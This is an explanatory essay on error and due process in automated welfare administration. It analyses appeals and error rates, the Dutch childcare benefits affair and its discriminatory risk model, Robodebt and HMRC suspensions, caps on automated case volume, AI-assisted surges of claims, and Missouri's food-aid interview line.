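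The complaint alleged that about 30 people had appealed in time and still lost care until their lawyers contacted the department. The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage of the case, and the state settled without a trial. But the count covers people who had lawyers, so it may leave out others who didn't.

The department could have programmed the computers to continue the old hours of care until an employee confirmed that the person had not appealed. If the employee forgot to check, the state would have paid for some extra hours of care instead of leaving a disabled person without help.

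HMRC could repay the Child Benefit it had wrongly stopped, but nobody can now provide the care that Elder missed in April, and the state never paid for it. A wrongful cut to home care therefore saves an agency money even if the person wins the appeal, so continuing care during the appeal is especially important.

The officials claimed immunity, as the Michigan supervisors had, but lost on appeal in December 2022. According to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the judges saw no fundamental difference between this case and Jacobs's, and concluded that beneficiaries had a clearly established right to adequate notice. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to repair the appeals process, explain cuts better and track key statistics.

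### What appeals show about people who did not appeal

Arkansas received 497 appeals about ARChoices in 2019. If the new assessment found 30 percent of about 8,800 people ineligible, or around 2,600, then at most about a fifth of them appealed. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and partly from the plaintiffs' side, but it fits Jerry Mashaw's objection that appeals uncover few of an agency's mistakes. According to Daw and colleagues, Mashaw concluded that agencies should protect claimants mainly by continuously measuring and managing their own accuracy, which he called the "management side of due process".

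Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions, people appeal 5 percent of them, and 90 percent of the appeals succeed. If the appeals officers are always right, 450 of the 500 appealed decisions were wrong.

These figures say almost nothing about the other 9,500 decisions. If all 9,500 were right, the agency was wrong 4.5 percent of the time. If they were all wrong, it was wrong 99.5 percent of the time. To narrow this range, one has to know how much more likely people are to appeal when the decision is wrong:

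| How many times likelier to appeal if the decision is wrong | Wrong decisions out of 10,000 | Share of wrong decisions appealed | Errors never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 9,000 | 5% | 8,550 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 9% | 4,550 |
| 36 | 2,000 | 22.5% | 1,550 |
| 81 | 1,000 | 45% | 550 |
| 191 | 450 | 100% | 0 |

The 90 percent success rate equals the error rate only in the first row, and the last row is the only one in which the people who didn't appeal accepted that the agency was right.

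Michigan's figures allow an estimate of the ratio for a real agency, because the state rechecked fraud findings that nobody had appealed. About 7 percent of its cases had gone to appeal, where judges upheld only 8 percent, and the agency reversed 70 percent of the rest. If every finding the judges did not uphold was wrong, people were between four and five times as likely to appeal a wrong finding as a right one. Idaho officials used to reconsider budgets when participants asked, and raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered. Staff thought only 10 to 15 percent of all budgets were too low, so the ratio there would be between roughly 9 and 15.

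With a ratio between 5 and 15, the invented agency would be wrong in about 38 to 64 percent of its decisions. This range is only a rough guide, because the Idaho staff were guessing, the Michigan judges didn't always find a decision wrong when they failed to uphold it, and both systems were unusually bad. The ratio could even be below 1 if the people an agency wrongs are also the least able to appeal, which is plausible in a programme for people with severe disabilities.

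An agency can estimate how many unappealed decisions are wrong by rechecking a random sample of them. If it rechecked 400 and found 20 percent wrong, the true share would probably be within about four points of that. Idaho had never checked how many people received too little under its formula.

### One appeal against a whole system

Appeals are a poor way to count errors, but they can expose their cause. In the Idaho case, sixteen people represented roughly 3,600 participants. Their lawsuit forced the department to reveal that it had built its budget formula on a fifth of its records, which affected everyone whose budget was set by the formula.

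Appeals are more useful against errors in automated rules than against scattered human errors, provided that the agency explains its decisions in enough detail for someone to recognise the rule. If a program subtracts too much for a certain answer, it does so for everyone who gives that answer, so one well-documented case is enough to find the fault. But if an assessor copies a score onto the wrong line, correcting that person's budget reveals little about anyone else's.

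An agency can also avoid a court ruling on its rule by conceding to the few people who challenge it. Jacqueline Dearmore, another plaintiff in the Elder case, said that Arkansas had cut her care from 143 to 103 hours a month even though she had appealed within 10 days and ticked a box asking to keep her hours. The department restored them three months later, after she sued. In an August 2026 opinion, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described a Missouri food-aid recipient with epilepsy who called about ten times for help with his renewal papers without reaching anyone. He got an interview after he joined a lawsuit, and the state approved his benefits.

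Each of these people got what they needed, but correcting their cases did not help others in the same position. In Idaho the claimants sued as a class, so the department could not end the case by raising 16 budgets. Jacobs sued over her own care, and the department did not have to stop the algorithm's cuts for other people until Griffen's ruling 18 months later.

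## Room for discretion: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

An appeal only helps if the person hearing it can change the outcome. Dutch parents whom the tax authority ordered to repay childcare benefit could appeal to a district court, and either side could then appeal to the highest administrative court. But until October 2019 that court held that nobody could reduce a repayment demand on the grounds that it was out of proportion to the parent's mistake. A parent who had paid the childminder slightly too little could appeal to the highest court and still owe the whole year's benefit.

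Discretion is the freedom of an official or judge to fit the outcome to the case. It is a friction because somebody has to look at the circumstances and decide, and because people then dispute the decision.

### Payment first, proof later

Under a 2005 law, parents buy care from a registered centre or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost, depending on their income. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law at the Dutch parliament's request, describes how the payments worked:

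1. Parents applied with an estimate of their childcare costs for the coming year.
2. The tax authority checked very little at this stage and paid nearly everyone an advance.
3. Parents paid the rest of the bill themselves. This contribution was compulsory, and they had to be able to prove it with bank statements.
4. The authority checked afterwards, sometimes going back five years, and claimed back what it thought it had overpaid.

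Advances are a sensible way to help people who can't afford to pay a nursery and wait for a refund. But they turn almost every correction into a debt, because the family has already spent the money.

In a hypothetical case, a couple's childcare costs €10,500 a year and the state covers 80 percent. They receive €8,400 and should pay the remaining €2,100 themselves, but they can prove only €1,800 of that payment.

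| | In proportion | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advance received | €8,400 | €8,400 |
| Costs they can prove | €10,200 | €10,200 |
| Benefit due | 80% × €10,200 = €8,160 | €0 |
| To repay | €240 | €8,400 |

The tax authority used the second method. If the couple had the same gap three years in a row, they would owe €25,200 instead of €720. Some real families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay the full amount for each of several years.

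### Where the all-or-nothing rule came from

Article 26 of the law required people to repay "the entire amount of the recovery". This wording seems to leave open how large the recovery should be. The couple would repay the entire amount whether the authority set it at €240 or €8,400.

In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had used fraudulent childminding agencies and paid no contribution. He thought the authority could arguably set their benefit provisionally at zero, but he advised reducing it instead, then assessing each case individually and letting parents show what they had really spent. The authority did not follow this advice and demanded the whole benefit back even from parents who had paid part of their contribution and acted in good faith.

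The state had reason to be strict about the contribution, because parents who pay nothing have little reason to object if an agency bills for too many hours. People who cheat also risk nothing if they only have to return the excess. Governments usually deter this with a penalty, but a penalty for fraud requires evidence of intent. The all-or-nothing rule worked like a penalty without that evidence. It cost the couple in the example €8,160 on top of their €240 overpayment, or 34 times the overpayment, while Michigan's fraud penalty was at most four times the overpayment.

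A hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it would have unreasonable effects, could have limited the damage. The Council of State, which advises on bills and contains the highest administrative court, warned that the bill needed one. The Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, replied that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a clause that covered only the test of a family's assets. It did not help parents with a missing payment, and parents still appealed in large numbers.

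### "Intent or gross negligence"

A family that suddenly owes €25,200 would have to pay €1,050 a month even over two years, so many families could manage only with a repayment plan based on their income. The authority refused such plans to people it had labelled as showing "intent or gross negligence" and would not cooperate in settling their debts, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

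Between 2012 and 2019 the authority gave this label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later review found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified, because the authority had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents why. Like the Robodebt refunds, this figure measures how many accusations the government could not support. Some of those people may have been careless or dishonest, but the authority treated everyone it labelled as if it had proof.

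Some parents still can't find out whether they had the label. The Council of State ruled on November 25, in an interim decision, that the benefits agency must give courts more information in disputes over this question (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026).

### Investigating families in groups

In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal ring had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits and go home. The case did not involve childcare, but politicians wanted tougher action against benefit fraud generally. The tax authority set up a team that used tips from staff across the ministries to pursue people who helped others commit fraud.

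One of its investigations, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency. The team assumed that 80 percent of the parents in such a case were "bad" and 20 percent "good", and the authority stopped benefits for whole groups. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and called it disproportionately harsh. Even if the assumption had been right, cutting off all 232 would have punished about 46 honest families, and the authority ultimately found no fraud.

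Assessing each family separately would have taken longer, but it was the step most likely to reveal the mistake. Case managers warned about the effects of the authority's policies, but senior managers ignored the warnings or never received them. From 2013, the authority apparently also instructed staff not to help the affected parents, who could complain only through a call centre.

### How much to blame the algorithm

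From 2011 a computer system let the authority check applications on a larger scale. A risk model selected suspicious applications for closer checks. It was trained on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect, and one of its many indicators was the applicant's nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory and broke European data protection law.

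Accounts of the affair disagree about how much this model explains. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. In *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State* (2020), Ranchordas writes that the affair cannot be blamed on technology as such, and points to human bias, incompetence and performance targets. Ranchordas argues that when a government judges an agency by the money it recovers, the agency tends to pursue people who can't easily prove it wrong. Marlies van Eck, a researcher on technology and tax law, takes a position in between. In an interview with Radboud Recharge, she blames administrators who were under pressure to tackle fraud and assumed that technology could easily deal with it.

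The order of events supports Ranchordas on the size of the debts. The authority rejected the State Advocate's advice about two years before it had the system, and the model did not calculate what anyone owed. The CAF team worked from staff tips, so the model probably did not select the best-known group of victims either. Even the 26,000 false accusations are hard to attribute to the model, because the fault found in the review of the labels was missing reasons and evidence.

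But the model did affect who got into trouble. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign nationals apply, and one in ten applicants in each group has the €300 gap from the earlier example. The model sends 2 percent of applications from Dutch nationals and 6 percent of those from foreign nationals to staff, picking at random within each group. All these figures are invented.

| | Dutch nationals | Foreign nationals |
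|---|---|---|
| Families caught with the gap | 20 | 60 |
| Total demanded, in proportion | €4,800 | €14,400 |
| Total demanded, all or nothing | €168,000 | €504,000 |

Removing nationality from the model would make the two columns equal, but 20 families in each group would still owe €8,400 for a €240 overpayment. Proportional demands would cut both totals by 97 percent, but foreigners would still owe three times as much. The Netherlands needed both changes, because proportional demands would have prevented most of the financial ruin, but only a change in how families were selected could have prevented the discrimination.

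### The highest court and the strict reading

A general rule of Dutch administrative law protects people from decisions that harm them out of proportion to the decision's purpose, unless a more specific law rules out such weighing. Some district judges found for parents, but the tax authority appealed and the Council of State overruled the judges. It held that the general rule did not apply to reclaimed childcare benefit, whatever share the authority wanted back.

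In the court's defence, the phrase "the entire amount" sounds strict, and parliament had declined to add a useful hardship clause. Dutch judges also tend to defer to parliament. The authority apparently left its general instructions out of the case files, so judges may not have known that the policy applied to thousands of families. Still, the Venice Commission concluded that the strict reading was never required, and noted that the same court routinely weighed proportionality in similar cases. The district judges' rulings also make it hard to argue that the law could be read only one way.

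In two judgments on October 23, 2019, the Council of State reversed its position and began to apply proportionality, although the relevant words of Article 26 had not changed. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2020 that the administrative courts had helped sustain a "ruthless application" of the law, beyond what the law required, and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That November, the Council of State acknowledged in its own review that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

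Parliament had meanwhile passed a law in mid-2020 that widened the hardship clause and created compensation for people wrongly labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. It also replaced the old wording of Article 26 from January 2021. Officials and judges can now take a family's circumstances into account and reduce a demand that would be out of proportion. But the government still pays in advance, so families can still end up in debt when their estimates turn out wrong. The government expected to pay about €22 billion through 8.3 million allowances in 2026, for childcare, rent, healthcare and other costs, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament of July 6, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

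### Does discretion let prejudice in?

Dutch officials already had plenty of discretion and used some of it badly, so more discretion may seem an odd remedy. They chose to let the model use nationality and to treat four-fifths of a group as cheats. According to Ranchordas, some parents reported that caseworkers had brought up their past addiction.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 complaints about the affair. It found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The complainants are not a random sample, so the rulings don't show how common discrimination was among all the parents, but they confirm that it happened repeatedly. In November 2021 the head of the Data Protection Authority also accused the Council of State,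 the highest Dutch administrative court, of discrimination (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

Fixed rules have an advantage here. Van Eck mentions students from South America who like the Dutch practice of identifying people by number instead of surname because they think it gives them a more equal chance. A model's indicators can also be easier to inspect than an official's motives. The Data Protection Authority could find that the model used nationality, but a prejudiced caseworker is unlikely to record nationality as a reason in the file.

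However, officials did harm mostly through their freedom to choose whom to suspect, and they lacked, or believed they lacked, the freedom to reduce a repayment demand. An agency can restrict the first freedom and allow the second. It can forbid staff to select people by nationality or to stop payments to a group, and still let them lower a debt that is far larger than the mistake behind it.

Prejudice can also affect whom officials show mercy. Suppose 100 Dutch families and 100 foreign families deserve to have their debt reduced, and officials reduce it for 90 of the Dutch families but only 60 of the foreign ones. Under the strict rule, all 200 families would owe the full amount. Now 50 do, and 40 of those are foreign. Both groups are better off, but the unequal treatment is still a serious wrong. The risk is real, since participants in one of the Dutch experiments on automation bias were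 more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

For most families, a better rule would have worked without any discretion. If the authority had calculated the benefit from the costs parents could prove, the couple in the example would have owed €240 regardless of their nationality or their caseworker's sympathy. The formula is cheaper than individual judgment and prevents most of the same errors. Discretion is worth the expense in cases a formula handles badly, such as when a childminder forged the invoices or a flood destroyed the bank statements. Officials who use discretion should record their reasons, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether they treated people equally. Because the reasons for the "gross negligence" labels are missing, the accusations were indefensible, and it is hard to find out why officials accused the people they did.

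### Compensation as of late 2026

The ministry's progress report gives these figures for December 31, 2025:

| | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as wronged | 43,753 |
| Recognised only after a full assessment | about 14,740 |
| Average award per recognised parent | €40,418 |
| Children paid up to €10,000 each | 115,368 |
| Total budget, 2020–2028 | €11.3 billion |

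Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and about 60 percent received only that. Parents with larger losses get more, under a formula that includes a quarter of the amount they lost plus €500 for each half-year their problems lasted. These awards had cost just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. The whole budget comes to about €258,000 per recognised parent, but it also covers help with debts, payments to children and former partners, further damages, and the staff who administer the scheme.

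A third of the recognised parents had failed a quick initial check and were recognised only after a caseworker went through their records year by year and listened to their account. This suggests individual assessment finds cases a quick check misses. Such assessment is also slow, and the agency had nearly 1,900 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

Some of those parents may not have been wronged, though. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). If so, fewer than 24,000 of the 43,753 were real victims. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority had stopped because they did not answer a letter. Assessors could count such a parent as wronged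 if the authority couldn't show that it had sent the letter. They did not use a database of letters sent and received that auditors have since found reliable.

The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejects the report in a letter of July 3 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She argues that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded, and that assessors considered several kinds of unfair treatment together. She refuses to repeat the assessments because doing so would frighten parents and cause delay. Those are good reasons not to reopen every case or ask anyone for money back, but the ministry could recheck a few hundred randomly chosen cases, with the parents' consent and a promise that nobody would lose anything. The government has compensated 43,753 people, but until it does such a check,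 the number it wronged will remain uncertain.

Parents can also claim for further losses, such as a home or a business. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. It aims to finish by the end of 2027. The committee that used to assess actual losses would have needed at least another 10 to 20 years, so the ministry now steers parents towards two faster routes that mostly use standard amounts. Parents who want an individual calculation again bear the burden of proof and must show that the affair caused their loss and how large it was.

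One of the faster routes, a foundation, had about 7,250 claims waiting in July. In September it was completing about 300 a month, and Palmen said it needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, clearing those claims alone would take until about the middle of 2028.

The courts have not managed to speed this up. The Council of State concluded in June that fining the agency for late decisions was no longer an effective incentive. On December 2 it added that it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on actual losses, so it would keep giving the agency a standard two weeks (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). The number of claims may also grow. On November 25 a court in The Hague held the state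 liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to parliamentary questions (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

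## Slow processing as a limit on harm

When an agency is slow to raise debts or stop payments, fewer people suffer before somebody notices a fault. This protection was an unplanned result of limited staff and the time each file took. But slow work has also kept thousands of Dutch parents waiting for compensation.

The size of the effect depends on three numbers:

wrongful adverse decisions = cases per week × error rate × weeks until the agency notices the fault

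Before Robodebt, Australian officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, or nearly 400 a week. From November 2016, the department started 10,000 to 20,000 reviews a week, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report. The table uses similar speeds, but its error rates and the 12 weeks before anyone notices the errors are invented.

| | Manual office | Automated, same accuracy | Automated, less accurate |
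|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per week | 400 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Weeks until noticed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrongful decisions | 480 | 18,000 | 54,000 |

An equally accurate automated office would do no more harm than the manual one only if it noticed the fault in about two days, before most of the first letters had arrived. Otherwise, it would need an error rate below 0.3 percent.

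The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of working slowly, because agencies often notice a fault only after enough people have complained. Suppose each office has to wrong 3,000 people before the problem is noticed. At a 10 percent error rate, that takes the automated office two weeks and the manual one 75. If managers take another six weeks to act, the automated office wrongs 9,000 more people and the manual one 240. Slowness still helps, mainly because it limits the number of new cases during that delay, but a slow office can also repeat the same mistake for a year and a half before anyone notices.

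Weekly figures from the National Audit Office show such a pile-up in Child Benefit. HMRC sped up suspensions in mid-September 2025. In the two weeks after it noticed the problem in mid-October, it suspended payments to about 5,600 more families, nearly a quarter of the total. At its August pace of about 300 a week, it would have suspended about 600. HMRC also seems to have reacted to the total number of calls rather than the share of enquiries that led to calls. In one week in mid-August, it took 85 calls about 871 open enquiries, or 10 percent. The share was not much higher in mid-October, at 13 percent, but HMRC was then taking over 2,000 calls a week.

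### The largest discrepancies first

Limited staff time also affected which people an agency pursued. Australia's tax data matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Officers had already taken the riskiest cases, so the 866,857 unopened matches that Robodebt was meant to pursue were largely the less promising ones.

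Pursuing everyone on such a list usually lowers the share of cases that turn out to be real debts. In this invented example, an officer's check costs A$200 a file:

| Discrepancies by size | Files | Real debts | People who owe nothing | Total owed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 20,000 | 16,000 (80%) | 4,000 | A$64 million | A$4 million |
| Next | 80,000 | 48,000 (60%) | 32,000 | A$72 million | A$16 million |
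| Rest | 200,000 | 70,000 (35%) | 130,000 | A$28 million | A$40 million |

Pursuing all three groups instead of only the first multiplies the number of files by 15 and the number of innocent people by more than 41. An agency that pays officers to check each file would stop after the second group, because checking the third would cost more than it could recover. If software makes each extra case almost free for the agency, the third group also looks worth pursuing, and 130,000 people have to prove that they owe nothing.

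The Australian plan would have made this worse by checking the weakest cases least thoroughly. In a November 2014 internal email reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a manager wrote that 260,000 people had a discrepancy for the latest year and that staff could process about 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews. The proposal would keep the old method for those reviews and give everyone else an automated calculation that nobody had verified with an employer.

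How far the share of real debts fell is less certain. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that the department had handled 100,000 generally higher-risk cases before the full launch, so the remaining cases might include more that were not debts. The Ombudsman found it reassuring that about 20 percent of people contacted turned out to have no debt, similar to the manual process's 17 percent in 2007–08 and 25.5 percent in 2009–10. But the new figure counted only people who had given the department an explanation that cleared them. Someone who never replied could end up with a debt based on averaged income, which counted as a success for the system, so the share of real debts could have fallen a long way without changing the 20 percent. However, one official wrote in 2014 that the 2011–12 data still contained tens of thousands of high-risk cases, so the remaining cases were not all weak.

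### A deliberate limit

An agency that automates can cap new cases to replace the limit that slow processing once imposed. When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit enquiries in March 2026, it opened 50 a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every one. Staff also called and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the new forms. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April, with a new working group to decide on further increases.

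The formula can help to set the cap. In 2025 HMRC took about 11 weeks to notice the problem, and 59 percent of the people it suspended were eligible. With the same delay and error rate, opening 50 cases a week would lead to about 325 wrongful suspensions, compared with roughly 14,000 the first time. An agency prepared to risk 1,000 wrongful suspensions could open about 150 cases a week.

Caps also delay genuine savings. If HMRC had taken ten weeks longer to stop paying the 9,300 ineligible families in the first rollout, it would have paid them roughly another £4.2 million, assuming two children each. That is a modest sum next to the £60 million HMRC expected to save. The cap should apply only to new suspensions and debts, because limiting how many appeals or reinstatements staff can handle would make the agency's mistakes last longer.

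A small start is of little use if nobody checks the results before expanding. Robodebt's online system began with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and launched fully in September. HMRC has been more careful, but it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by late July 2026. At 100 a week, that would have taken until early 2027, so it must have raised the cap again. Only about 650 of those enquiries had been closed, so HMRC was expanding before it knew how most cases would end, although its quality checks may have given it some confidence.

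### What should raise or lower the cap

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that an agency can safely speed up. By the end of February 2017, the Australian department had recorded complaints equal to less than 1 percent of the Robodebt letters it had sent. But approaches to the Commonwealth Ombudsman about Centrelink rose by 87 percent, from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The Ombudsman thought the department had resolved many problems by reassessing debts without recording a complaint. One woman emailed the minister to say she had lost her job because of the stress, and even that does not seem to have been recorded as a complaint. Her debt fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55 after a manual reassessment.

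Appeals take months and miss everyone who gives up, so the best basis for raising a cap on case numbers is a random sample of recent cases, including people who never replied. The Ombudsman suggested a similar test for Robodebt debts. HMRC could have done one in September 2025, when it had suspended payments to about 2,000 families and had not yet sped up the suspensions. A payroll check on 100 of those families would probably have found about 20 with a job in Britain.

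An agency should decide in advance what error rate it will accept, and raise the cap only if the error rate in the audited sample is lower than that. Complaints and calls are still a good reason to lower the cap or stop, because they arrive sooner than audit results.

### When claimants get faster too

Effort also limits how many applications and appeals people send to the government, and AI is reducing that effort. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions where AI-assisted requests strained a public service. Nine concerned benefits and social protection. In Brazil, some people sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attributed most of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and received some letters of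 over 4,000 pages.

To find these cases, the researchers had a language model list services that might be affected in 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidates. The model then searched the web for evidence and criticised its own case files, and a person reviewed the results. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make this particular service easier to use.
- There was evidence that the number or complexity of requests had changed.
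- An official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

In 87 percent of the cases, AI helped people write text that they then submitted themselves. There was not yet evidence of software that finds a government website and completes the whole application.

Schmitz and colleagues also propose a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five affect how likely a surge is: what AI agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service, how much work a request used to take, and how much a successful applicant gains. The other eight affect how much damage a surge would do. Four concern the agency's capacity to absorb extra work, which is greater if it uses structured forms and digital identity checks. The rest are rigid budgets and entitlements, legal duties to process every request, budgets set on the assumption that many eligible people won't claim, and the cost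 of each successful request. The matrix is based mostly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts new ones.

Many welfare benefits look exposed on this list because they are valuable, hard to claim and underclaimed. In Herd and Moynihan's older figures, about 65 percent of eligible Americans received food aid. If AI helped all the others claim it, the caseload would rise by about half, even with no improper applications.

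### Is AI the cause?

The evidence suggests but does not establish that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 of their cases have data on volumes over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Because the collection includes only cases where somebody blamed AI, it can't show how often demand rose for other reasons, or how often people used AI without causing a surge.

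The researchers argue that any explanation other than AI would require many separate sources to have made the same mistake. This argument has some force because officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. But officials read the same news, so they could make the same mistake, and it is more comfortable to blame a backlog on a chatbot than on a shortage of staff. The case for AI is stronger for longer and more complicated requests, which appeared in 76 cases, because officials can often recognise AI-written text. An increase in the number of requests, which appeared in 50 cases, has many more possible causes.

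In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, the legal scholars Tomlinson and Meers (2026) say that the causes of changing demand on justice systems are complex and under-researched, and point out that new legislation can also bring in more claims. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which settles workplace disputes, estimates that its workload rose 70 percent in three years. It attributes only part of the rise to AI (The Next Web, *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*).

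### The quickest remedies

Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures:

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | 14 | Japan blocked some public comments by internet address | Keeps out people with less money or digital skill |
| Redesign the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to verify court case numbers | Large changes can take years |
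| Use AI to process requests | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | Legal limits, bias and unclear responsibility |

Adding friction is the quickest remedy for a surge in claims because an agency can raise a fee or close an online channel without rebuilding anything. The researchers expect it to work against most surges, as it has before, but to make access less fair. A fee that barely affects a company filing claims in bulk may stop someone on benefits from filing at all, and many jurisdictions ban fees for welfare applications anyway. A longer form is also unfair, since people with a good AI agent can complete it easily and everyone else has to do the work themselves.

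Before adding friction to appeals, an agency should check how many of the additional appeals succeed. If appeals double from 1,000 to 2,000 and 40 percent still succeed, the agency corrects 400 more decisions than before, and making appeals harder would leave those errors in place. If the success rate falls to 20 percent, the extra appeals add work without correcting any more decisions, and there is a better argument for restricting them.

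mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) discusses two other ways to cope. One is to choose at random among applicants above a certain standard, as the British Academy does. This might suit grants, but a benefit agency can't hold a lottery for money that the law says people are owed. The other is to make one person's request useful to others, as mySociety does by publishing the answers to freedom of information requests. A benefit agency could do something similar when an appeal exposes a fault in a general rule, by finding everyone else the rule affected and correcting their decisions before they have to appeal.

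## Procedures that mostly kept eligible people out

An agency that adds a fee or a longer form to slow a flood of claims assumes the hurdle will mostly deter people who shouldn't get the money. Researchers have tested this assumption on several existing hurdles by looking at who dropped out. Their results give better estimates of E, the harm to eligible people whom a check deters, than any of the scandals do.

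### Missouri's telephone interview

According to Fortune (2024), campaigners point out that federal regulations require the food-aid interview but the statute does not, while the department that wrote the rule called the interview critically important. The interview can be useful, because a caseworker can clear up a contradiction on a form that would otherwise lead to a refusal.

Missouri had federal permission to let applicants phone in for the interview instead of giving them a set time. A federal judge explained how this worked in May 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Holmes v. Knodell*:

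1. The day after the state registered an application, an automatic dialler rang the applicant once, or once a day for two days in an emergency case.
2. Anyone who answered and had 20 to 30 minutes free could press 1, and might then wait on hold. Anyone who pressed 2, because they were busy, never got another call from the dialler.
3. Everyone else had to ring the interview line. If the queue was already long, the phone system estimated the wait and added two hours. If that went past closing time, it played a message and hung up.
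4. If there had been no interview after 30 days, the computer refused the application, whatever the applicant had tried.

The line was open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 it routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July it turned away 64,053 calls. The phone system offered appointments only to callers who had got into the queue, and the whole state had 15 telephone slots an hour, or 180 in a 12-hour day, while the dialler usually made 1,300 to 2,500 calls a day.

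Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, applied in January 2022. She had no internet access or reliable transport, so she paid a relative to drive her to an office, where she asked for an interview in person. Staff told her to wait for a call. She answered when it came, but nobody was on the line. The next day she called, heard that 472 people were ahead of her, and waited two hours without reaching anyone. When she called again the day after, 692 people were ahead of her. In February the state denied her application for not completing an interview, though it did not dispute that she had been eligible.

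The judge held that refusing everyone on the thirtieth day, whether or not they had tried to get an interview, was arbitrary and violated due process under the *Mathews* factors.

The ruling is inconsistent about how common this kind of refusal was in Missouri. For one month in 2023, it gives the figure as about half of all applications in one place and about half of all refusals in another. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri (2025) put the share at 48.22 percent of applications in March 2025. In Los Angeles in 2018–19, missed interviews ended about 34 percent of online applications, which was 65 percent of refusals. Depending on which version of the 2023 figure is right, Missouri was either much worse than Los Angeles or possibly a little better.

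The state had made little progress on either measure by the time of the 2025 order. The average wait on the interview line was almost 50 minutes and the longest was just over six hours. The court ordered the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to refuse no more than 20 percent of applications over missed interviews. It also barred the state from refusing anyone who had made reasonable attempts to get an interview. An applicant could meet that standard by making two calls that the system turned away, waiting more than 15 minutes on two calls, visiting an office or booking an appointment.

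That last rule needs few extra staff. Callers already type in a case number or Social Security number, so the state should be able to look up most of their attempts to call. The rule also separates the interview from the automatic refusal. An interview may catch mistakes, but a refusal that depends on whether the state answers the phone isn't based on whether the person is eligible.

### When callers ring back

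Missouri's agency estimated that it needed about 400 people working only on interviews to answer 80 percent of calls within two minutes. It had 200 to 300, who also did other work. Daw and colleagues think it probably used Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres, and argue that this formula doesn't suit welfare offices. It assumes that callers who hang up won't call back, so every hang-up shortens the queue. But people who need food and can get it only by completing an interview tend to call again.

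A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose 600 new applicants ring each day and a planner is willing to let 10 percent of calls end in a hang-up. Under the standard assumption, the office needs to answer 540. In the long run, the 60 people a day it can't serve must give up for good, and the number of hang-ups depends on how many times they try first:

hang-ups per day = (new callers − calls answered) ÷ share of hang-ups after which the caller gives up

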